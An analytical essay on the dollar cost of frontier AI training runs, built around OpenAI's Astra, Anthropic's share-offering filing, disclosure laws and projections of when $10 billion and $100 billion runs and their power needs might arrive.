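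The evidence for a slowdown is stronger when measured by cost, which does not depend on number format or utilisation. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a record run in September 2026 would have cost about $2.1 billion. Astra's 260 million chip-hours would cost half that to rent, and less than a third of it on an amortised basis. Even a 180-day run would have cost only $1.7 billion to rent. To reach $2.1 billion, OpenAI would have had to add a good deal of reinforcement learning or use far more than the 100,000 chips it has mentioned.

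Comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and Astra, avoids the doubts about Grok 4. Axios reports that OpenAI described Astra as its largest run ever, so both are frontier runs for the company. OpenAI went from about 25,000 A100s to about 100,000 Blackwell chips, each eight times as fast as an A100, and probably ran them for a similar length of time. Training compute rose about 45-fold in three and a half years, or 3-fold a year. The purchase cost of the cluster rose from $800 million to perhaps $5.5 billion, or about 1.7-fold a year. The purchase cost is what matters for a funding limit, and it has grown much more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

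But growth in the record has slowed before. In the 23 months after GPT-4, the highest compute estimate rose only 2.4-fold, to Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the start of February 2025, that growth of about 1.6-fold a year might have looked like the end of scaling. Later that month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, which brought average growth since GPT-4 back up to 5-fold a year.

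The record rises in steps because a developer has to finish a new generation of cluster before it can train a new generation of model. The current slow stretch began with Grok-3 and had lasted 19 months when Astra came out, so it is not yet longer than the previous one. But the previous stretch ended with a ninefold jump, while Astra only doubled the record.

Several things other than a shortage of money could have held runs back. One is that companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a much larger pretraining run would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI, because it would have tied up about half of the roughly 500,000 GPUs the company had at the start of 2025 for three months.

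New hardware also caused trouble. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that a difficult start with Nvidia's chips might have delayed very large models, and that the problem was over. Brockman agreed but gave no details.

Developers could also get more compute from their existing clusters by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer training times account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but it makes little economic sense to train for more than about nine months. If training times stopped growing and other trends continued, compute growth would slow from 5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Astra's run probably lasted less than four months, so OpenAI chose to stop well before the nine-month limit. Nine months on the same chips would have produced about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

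Total spending on computing has shown no similar pause. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the largest runs have grown more slowly than this, developers have been spending the extra money on other computing, which is consistent with a return limit. A funding limit seems unlikely, because these companies keep raising and spending several times more each year.

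Hardware for a larger run already exists. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, the whole site could perform 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 109 days, six times Astra's estimate. SpaceXAI may need much of that capacity for other work.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that another 400,000 GPUs would come online for whatever OpenAI trains after Astra, PC Gamer reported. If OpenAI used them all for one run, with the same duration, utilisation and chip speed as Astra's, the run would use about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Releasing that model by July 2027 would return training compute to growth of 5-fold a year from Astra onward. The model would still have only about a fifth of the compute it would have if training compute had grown 5-fold a year since GPT-4.

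### What the record leaves out

All of this assumes that Astra is the largest run. No other model had a higher estimate in the data behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, dated 26 November 2026, but about half of the 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

Missing cost estimates can only bias the recorded maximum downward, because adding a model's estimate can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the missing models are mostly recent, the gaps also make recent growth look slower than it was.

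The gaps have a technical cause as well as a commercial one. Epoch AI's method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores was off by about 2.2-fold on average in Epoch's tests, and it does not work for reasoning models. These models use extra computing while they answer, so they score higher than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, and eight have no training compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

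Anthropic is the most important omission from the database's highest estimates. The top seven all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Suppose half of that went on research, and a tenth of the research share went on final runs, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic would then be spending about $2 billion a year on final runs, and putting half of that into a single model would match Astra's rental cost. These proportions are guesses, but unless they are far too high, Anthropic is much more likely to be missing because nobody outside the company has enough information to make an estimate than because its models cost less to train.

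Epoch AI's data can also lag behind releases. Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but in September 2026, the month Astra came out, its summary of key findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The data also leaves out models that developers train but never announce.

Astra's estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum for the largest run of 2026, within the estimate's margin of error. There is a real slowdown in the public record, but it is only a reasonable guess that actual runs have slowed too, and a single disclosure from Anthropic or Google could overturn it.

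### What executives say a model costs

Executives' figures are often far higher than any in the table. In August 2026, Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment company Cisco, said that training a frontier model costs $3–5 billion and that a developer would need $20–30 billion in revenue to earn it back. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, which reported his remarks in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* ("A closed AI model burns $5 billion and may be outdated in months"), gave no basis for the cost figure.

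This figure is hard to believe as the price of one final run, because $3–5 billion would rent 100,000 Blackwell chips for 10 to 17 months at $4 per chip-hour. It would be unremarkable as the cost of buying a cluster, since Astra's probably cost about $5.5 billion. It could also be a high-end development cost, which for Astra might reach about $3.5 billion, including reinforcement learning but excluding staff. Cisco sells equipment to AI data centres and does not train frontier models, so Patel may have been repeating a number that circulates in the industry.

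Dario Amodei is in a better position to know, but his general statements raise the same problem. In 2024 he expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within two years. The most expensive model of 2024 in Epoch AI's cost table is Meta's Llama 3.1, at $50 million. Models whose training began in 2024 would have appeared later, but even Grok 4, the most expensive model of 2025, is listed at only half of the $1 billion he expected. If he meant the purchase cost of the cluster, both of his figures were about right.

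Amodei has been more specific about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which he said cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI had estimated the model's compute from its benchmark scores at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as for Llama 3.1. The outside estimate agrees with Amodei's figure in this case, where he named a model and clearly meant the cost of training it.

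## Why do developers not publish the cost, and what do their accounts show?

Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusual, because developers of leading commercial models rarely disclose what a particular model cost to train. They used to publish more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the training compute for every version of the model, but its technical report on GPT-4, three years later, left out the model's size, the hardware and the compute, citing competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

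### Why developers keep quiet

A rival that knows the cost of a run can estimate how much compute the run used. If the rival has fitted its own scaling law, it can then predict how good a model it could train with that much compute and compare that with the model the developer sells. If the developer's model is much better, the difference comes from methods, and the rival can't catch up just by buying more chips.

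Some of the developers that do publish have less to protect. Meta published the chip-hours for Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also gives its models away, published a dollar figure for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of building the model. A developer worried about its investors might reasonably conclude that even a correct figure for a final run is risky to publish.

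Cloud prices are another reason developers don't publish the cost. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They negotiate the rent privately. A developer that published both the chip-hours and the cost of a run would reveal the price it pays per chip-hour, which its cloud company would probably not want other customers to know.

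Specialists have to guess what developers pay for computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 in 2024 for the equivalent of an hour on one H100. The 2025 figures are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may pay less per unit of capacity because it uses many chips designed by Google and Amazon, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. OpenAI's estimate of its competitor's capacity could also be wrong.

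Even a single company can pay different prices for compute, depending on the contract. Anthropic attributed its loss in the third quarter of 2026 to buying $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, at prices significantly higher than it pays under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Suppose a run takes 200 million chip-hours, and a chip costs $4 an hour on a multi-year contract and $6 on a short-term one. The run costs $800 million at the first price and $1.2 billion at the second. The higher figure may be better even if the run used only chips on multi-year contracts, because without the run, the company could have used those chips to serve customers and rented fewer short-term chips at $6 an hour.

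Ordinary accounts don't list the cost of a single run. Experiments, training and serving share the same rented chips, and the developer pays rent on them whichever job they are doing. US accounting rules also generally treat research as an expense when it happens. A developer's spending on an unfinished model therefore goes into that quarter's computing expenses, whereas a film studio carries the cost of an unfinished film on its balance sheet.

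Accounting explains why the figure is missing from financial statements, but not why developers keep it secret. Engineers schedule every job on a cluster, so they know how many chip-hours a run took. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B recorded them to the half hour. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have also published accounts detailed enough to separate research computing from serving. Competition is therefore the best-supported reason for the secrecy, and the one OpenAI gave.

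### What the law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to publish the cost of a run.

| Rules | What developers must disclose about training | Who receives it | Does it include dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, training time and energy use | EU and national authorities, on request | No |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The public | No |
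| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The public and a state office | No |
| US securities rules | Expenses of the whole company | The public, once a company applies to sell it shares | Yes, but not for each run |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose cost. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document the compute and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy use. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation. The form accompanying the EU's voluntary code of practice also has a field for training time in chip-days, broken down by type of chip.

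An official who knows the number of chip-days needs only a price per chip-day to calculate the rental cost. For GPT-6 Astra, the estimated 260 million chip-hours would be reported as 10.8 million chip-days. But the Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and the summary that developers must publish covers the training data, not the computing.

SB 53, a safety law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Each new frontier model also needs a report on its intended uses and risk assessments. The law defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a report may show that a model is above the threshold, but not how far above.

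New York came closer to regulating developers by how much they spend on training. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A developer near that threshold would have had to calculate the cost of its training runs, but not publish it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced the spending threshold with one based on annual revenue.

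Securities rules require a company to disclose dollar figures only when it wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had never filed periodic reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before its share offering, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing (Anthropic, 2026), but the public version did not appear until 26 October.

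A company that files with the SEC must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were about $34.5 billion, so a $1 billion run would be about 3% of them and could easily be reported as part of a larger total. Not reporting a $10 billion run separately would be much harder to justify. The SEC also lets companies black out contract terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential, so a public filing need not include cloud prices either.

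### What the accounts contain

The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the best evidence so far of what a leading developer spends on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026 as $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure was just over half of the company's operating expenses. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, which brings the first nine months to about $18.9 billion.

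Anthropic does not appear to report the cost of training separately from the cost of serving. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists all computing as one expense for the half-year, with the other main expenses being $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. The company's own measure of "compute efficiency" also combines training and serving. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that this measure divides revenue by the whole cost of computing. It reached 2.08 in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion. Franzen and Tully both went through the expenses without citing a figure for training, so the filing probably has none.

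Anthropic may close this gap outside its accounts. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The paper is the place to start for a narrower estimate of Anthropic's research share than the one below.

Epoch AI used reports in The Information to work out how Anthropic's 2025 spending was split between training and serving its models. Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training. It expected $4.5 billion of revenue with a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. These figures put the total for training and serving at $6.8 billion.

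The S-1 makes it possible to check the $6.8 billion total. If revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion, about $2 billion of it came in the fourth quarter. Tully reports that Anthropic earned 67 cents that quarter for every dollar it spent on computing, so computing cost about $2.9 billion. Subtracting this and the $2.3 billion for the first half from the total leaves about $1.5 billion for the third quarter. That is plausible because it falls between the first-half average of $1.2 billion a quarter and the fourth quarter's $2.9 billion, so the press reports seem sound.

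The same split is available for three other developers.

| Company and period | Total compute | Research compute | Research share | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion | About 74% | Press reports and Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% | Press reports |
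| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $180 million | $142 million | 79% | Company filing |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $192 million | $183 million | 95% | Company filing |

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts because they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue of $27 million on computing for research, and only $9 million on serving its models. OpenAI's research share fell as its business grew. A developer's research share is therefore likely to be lower in 2026 than in 2025 if its sales have grown faster than its computing.

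OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are hard to compare directly because the companies treat sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic pays for the computing its partners use to run Claude and counts all of the resulting revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind Microsoft's sales of its models and counted only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that sales through partners used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Excluding that compute, as OpenAI would, raises research's share of Anthropic's compute from 60% to about 67%.

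The accounts are much less useful for developers inside larger companies. Google rents some chips to outsiders and uses others for search and advertising, so its total spending reveals little about spending at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip).

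### From total spending to one run

Company accounts allow a top-down estimate, which needs no information about the model or its chips:

Run cost = total compute spending × research share × largest run's share of research compute

For a company that rents its chips, this gives the rental cost at the prices the company actually pays. The spending should cover roughly the period of the run. For Anthropic, that can be the first nine months of 2026, since nine months is about the longest that Epoch AI thinks a run should last.

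Anthropic's research share for those months is unknown, but its revenue limits the possibilities:

Research share = 1 − (serving cost per dollar of revenue × revenue ÷ compute spending)

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion. If serving had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as in 2025, it would have been $19.9 billion, more than the company's entire computing bill. Serving must therefore have become cheaper relative to sales. At 50 cents, only $2.3 billion would be left for research, which is below the 2025 pace and hard to believe. A cost of 20 to 40 cents is more reasonable, and would leave 65% to 30% of the computing bill for research.

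The last factor is the least certain. Denain and Wu estimate it at only a tenth for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million for all the models the company released. That is 7% of its computing spending that year. If their shares for the two Chinese developers apply to the periods in the table, final runs cost MiniMax about $33 million in nine months and Z.ai about $22 million in six.

Each of those amounts can cover several models, and the largest run cannot have cost more than the total. If Anthropic's final runs took a tenth of its research compute and the largest took a third of that, the largest run used about 3%, which can serve as a lower bound. The assumed upper bound for a single run is 25%, slightly more than the share MiniMax spent on all of its final runs.

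| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | $18.9 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Research share | 30% | 65% |
| Largest run's share of research compute | 3% | 25% |
| Cost of the largest run | $170 million | $3.1 billion |

The upper figure is 18 times the lower one, mostly because of the last factor. The lower figure, $170 million, looks too low. At $4 an hour per chip, it would rent enough Blackwell chips for about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, a third of the estimated training compute for Grok-3. Anthropic would need far more efficient methods than xAI had to train a leading model in 2026 with so little compute.

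The upper bound is easier to defend. Josh You gave the example of OpenAI using half of its chips for three months on one run, which he called "pretty irresponsible". A run using the same share of Anthropic's computing for three months would cost nearly $5 billion at the company's third-quarter rate of spending. A $3.1 billion run would be a large risk, but not an absurd one. A $10 billion run in those nine months is close to impossible, since it would have taken more than half of the computing Anthropic paid for, and most of what was left after serving customers.

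The method can be checked against OpenAI's Astra, which has a bottom-up cost estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, the research compute budget is $25 billion. Applying the same 3% and 25% shares gives a range of $750 million to $6.3 billion for the largest run. Astra's estimated rental cost of $1.0 billion, or 4% of research compute, is near the bottom of that range.

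Astra's share might be higher than that because the $50 billion covers the whole year, and OpenAI had spent only part of it when it released Astra in September. The estimate for Astra may also leave out reinforcement learning. But the chip count makes the top of the range very unlikely, since even 180 days on 100,000 chips would cost only $1.7 billion. The bottom-up figure is more reliable when outsiders know the number of chips. The top-down method is most useful for a company like Anthropic, whose runs have no public chip count.

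The computing line in Anthropic's accounts may soon become harder to use. In the first half of 2026, the company's capital expenditure was only $482 million, so nearly all of its computing bill was for capacity that other companies owned. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips for data centres that others operate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that Anthropic expects this dedicated infrastructure to replace expensive short-term compute. As it does, the computing line will include depreciation on the company's own chips as well as rent. A run that used the same amount of computing could then look cheaper in the accounts because Anthropic owned more of the hardware.

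The top-down formula also matters for the capital ceiling, because a developer can change two of its three factors without raising money. If Astra took 4% of OpenAI's research compute, OpenAI could pay for a run five times as expensive within the same budget by raising that share to 20%, but it would have to give up about $4 billion of other research. OpenAI did not do this in 2026, which suggests that it expected more from the other research than from a larger run, although it may also have had trouble getting enough chips to work together in one place.

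## When would a run cost $10 billion or $100 billion?

The date of the first $10 billion run depends on what developers choose to do with their research budgets as well as on what they can afford, but an extrapolation shows what different growth rates would imply:

Years to target = ln(target cost ÷ present cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Astra's estimated rental cost was about $1 billion in September 2026. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year from there, it will reach $10 billion after ln(10) ÷ ln(3.5) = 1.84 years, in mid-2028 (ln is the natural logarithm). It will reach $100 billion after another 1.84 years, in spring 2030.

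| Yearly growth | $10 billion, from $1 billion | $100 billion, from $1 billion | $10 billion, from $0.5 billion | $100 billion, from $0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 2.4-fold | Spring 2029 | Late 2031 | Early 2030 | Autumn 2032 |
| 1.7-fold | Early 2031 | Spring 2035 | Spring 2032 | Summer 2036 |

Astra's amortised cost was about $580 million, so the last two columns give the approximate dates based on an owner's costs instead of cloud prices. Halving the starting cost delays both dates by about seven months at the fastest growth rate and 16 months at the slowest. The growth rate matters more, since a $100 billion run comes five years later at the slowest rate than at the fastest.

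The 3.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's current figure for training costs, and the 2.4-fold rate is Cottier and colleagues' figure for 2016 to 2023. If costs grow 3-fold a year, the rate that best fits the estimates for individual models since 2020, a run would cost $10 billion in autumn 2028 and $100 billion in autumn 2030.

The 1.7-fold rate is how fast the purchase cost of OpenAI's training cluster grew each year between GPT-4 and Astra. World spending on AI chips is growing at about the same rate. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year. The cost of the largest run would grow about 1.7-fold a year if the run kept its share of the world's chip spending. At 3.5-fold growth, its share would double every year. A small share can double a few times without much trouble, so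 the fastest rate is believable for $10 billion but much less so for $100 billion.

### From dollars to gigawatts

The industry measures data centres by the power that their computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If it lasts five years, using all of it for 100 days costs:

($38 billion ÷ 5 + $0.9 billion) × 100 ÷ 365 = $2.3 billion

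A $10 billion run of that length would need about 4.3 gigawatts, and a $100 billion run about 43 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that 30 gigawatts is about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of the UK's. The $100 billion run would therefore need more power than the UK can generate.

The five-year life is a simplification. Epoch AI's more detailed model includes the cost of capital and assumes that buildings last longer than chips, but it gives the same total of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. The total rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A $10 billion run would then need 2.8 or 5.2 gigawatts, respectively.

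Using cloud prices changes the conversion more. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt French site with close to 500,000 chips. Renting that many for 100 days at $4 per chip-hour would cost $4.8 billion, twice the owner's cost, so the same budget would pay for only half as much capacity. Astra fits both conversions. Its 100,000 chips would draw about 0.2 gigawatts, and running them for 109 days would cost $0.5 billion at an owner's cost and $1.0 billion at cloud prices.

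| Length of run and cost basis | Power for $10 billion | Power for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, owner's cost | 4.3 GW | 43 GW |
| 100 days, rental at $4 an hour | 2.1 GW | 21 GW |
| Nine months, owner's cost | 1.6 GW | 16 GW |
| Nine months, rental at $4 an hour | 0.8 GW | 8 GW |

The largest sites today have about one gigawatt of power capacity. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026 at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second at 946. Epoch AI has also given a figure of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, which would make it the largest. The biggest planned site in the ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

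Two sites the size of Fairwater could host a 100-day run that costs their owner $10 billion. A developer paying cloud prices could spend $10 billion by renting a single existing site for nine months. A 100-day run that costs the owner $100 billion would need 19 sites the size of Fairwater.

News reports often mention $100 billion clusters, which will arrive much sooner than $100 billion training runs. Fairwater will cost more than $100 billion, according to *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), a summary of Epoch AI's site estimates. A 100-day run on the whole site would cost its owner about $5 billion, and a nine-month run about $14 billion. A 100-day run costing $100 billion would require $1.6 trillion of data centres.

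OpenAI's plans show the same gap. At $4 per GPU-hour, the 400,000 GPUs planned for Astra's successor would cost $4.2 billion for a run as long as Astra's and about $10 billion for nine months. OpenAI could therefore spend $10 billion on a run using chips it already expects to have, if it were willing to use them for little else. Quartz (2026) reported that Stargate, the data-centre programme OpenAI shares with Oracle and SoftBank, had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and a target of 10. All 10 gigawatts would cost about $85 billion a year to own and operate, so a run that used the entire programme would still take 14 months to reach $100 billion.

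### What physics and construction allow

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated the largest run that each physical constraint would permit by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Astra's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 11 to 320 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 21 to 2,100 |
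| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 110 to 5,300 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 64 to 210,000 |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3,200 to 110,000 |

Considering the constraints together, Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It thought power was the most likely obstacle, followed by chips. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, $10 billion would rent about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028, a tenth of the computing in that run. In spring 2030, $100 billion would rent about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, twice what Epoch AI thought would probably be feasible.

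The power estimate depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI expected US data centres to have up to 90 gigawatts in 2030, of which 60 would go to uses other than AI. It then assumed that the largest company would get a third of the remaining 30 and use 80% of its share for a single run, which would give that run about 8 gigawatts.

The 80% looks far too high. Epoch AI later found that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. At that split, training would get only about 3.3 gigawatts of the largest company's power. But 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030 now looks too low, because Epoch AI has since projected that US AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

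In a study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI concluded that the largest runs in 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Using 4 gigawatts for 100 days would cost an owner about $9 billion, and using 16 gigawatts for nine months would cost about $100 billion. So even if the power forecast is right, the cost could vary by a factor of about ten.

The largest sites also have far fewer chips than a $100 billion run would need. Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects the largest site in January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million.

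#### Building time

Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build. For a model to be released in spring 2030 after a 100-day run, training would have to start by about January 2030, so construction of the data centres would have to start by the end of 2027. For a $10 billion run in mid-2028, construction would have had to start in early 2026, and the sites that could host that run are already being built.

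In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. A 100-day run costing its owner $100 billion would need $1.6 trillion of plant, which by this estimate would take even longer to build up.

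Most of the evidence since then suggests faster growth than the essay forecast. The essay forecast Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI now expects the site to become the world's largest. OpenAI's spending on computing has also grown 3-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold in the essay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, one site would reach 4.3 gigawatts in mid-2028. The announced sites reach little more than 2 gigawatts, so either someone will announce a much larger one soon or the doubling will slow.

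#### The longest useful run

Training for longer reduces the power needed for a run of a given cost, but it also leaves the developer with older methods and chips. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. An earlier start gives more training time, but the developer then misses the improvements that arrive after the run begins. If methods and chips together improve by a factor of g each year, the best length is:

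Best length in years = 1 ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If that trend continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with Epoch AI's 90% range running from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster progress makes long runs less attractive. If methods improved 10-fold a year, g would be 13.5 and the best length would fall to 4.6 months. OpenAI's methods may have been improving unusually fast in 2026, which could help explain why it probably trained Astra for less than four months. If so, the nine-month rows in the table of power needs understate the power required, and a $100 billion run would need closer to the 43 gigawatts of a 100-day run.

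*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of the theory's assumptions are false. Past runs fit all but the shortest of the limits the theory predicts, but the data do not support its account of how researchers behave. The nine-month figure is best treated as a rule of thumb.

#### Training across several sites

In 2024, Epoch AI expected a single campus to have at most about 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, so a $100 billion run would almost certainly have to use several campuses. Each campus would process part of a batch of data, and the campuses would then exchange the resulting adjustments to the model before starting the next batch.

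Epoch AI calculated how much splitting a run across sites would slow training. If an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joined the sites, signal travel time would add 110 milliseconds to each exchange. That would still allow 240 million exchanges in 300 days, which is more than enough. The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single high-end network switch would need about five seconds per exchange, which would limit the run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. This is enough for the $10 billion run of 2028 but not for the $100 billion run of 2030. Developers could raise the limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP by using many switches at once, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

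Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Splitting a run this way makes the total power available to a company more important than the size of its largest site.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner made some of the best-known forecasts in 2024. That June, Amodei told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. In November, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that developers might go above $10 billion in 2026 and hoped to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

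In his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster in 2026 would have the equivalent of about a million H100s, draw one gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. The number of chips and the power would then grow tenfold every two years, so that by 2030 the largest cluster would draw 100 gigawatts and cost more than $1 trillion.

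| Forecast from 2024 | What happened, or what developers now plan |
|---|---|
| Amodei: runs of $10 billion or more by 2026 | Astra cost about $1.0 billion at rental prices |
| Amodei: $100 billion clusters by 2027 | Fairwater, at more than $100 billion, is due in 2028 |
| Aschenbrenner: 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in 2026 | Colossus 2 has 1.5 million and about 1 GW |
| Aschenbrenner: 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW in 2028 | Hyperion should have 3.7 million in January 2028; Fairwater should have 2.3 GW |
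| Epoch AI: training compute growing 4-fold a year | Astra's estimated compute is almost exactly on the trend |

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 were very accurate, though a little low for chips. His figures for 2028 look about three times too high for chips and four times too high for power. Amodei was also roughly right about clusters, though perhaps a year early. His forecast for the cost of a training run was ten times too high, unless he meant the price of the hardware.

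Both men predicted the construction of data centers more accurately than anyone could have predicted the size of a training run from it. OpenAI trained Astra on the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the cluster Aschenbrenner had predicted for that year. Larger sites existed by then, but the companies using them also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A forecaster who assumes that each new site will be used for a single enormous run in its first months will predict the $10 billion run too early, even with perfect information about construction.

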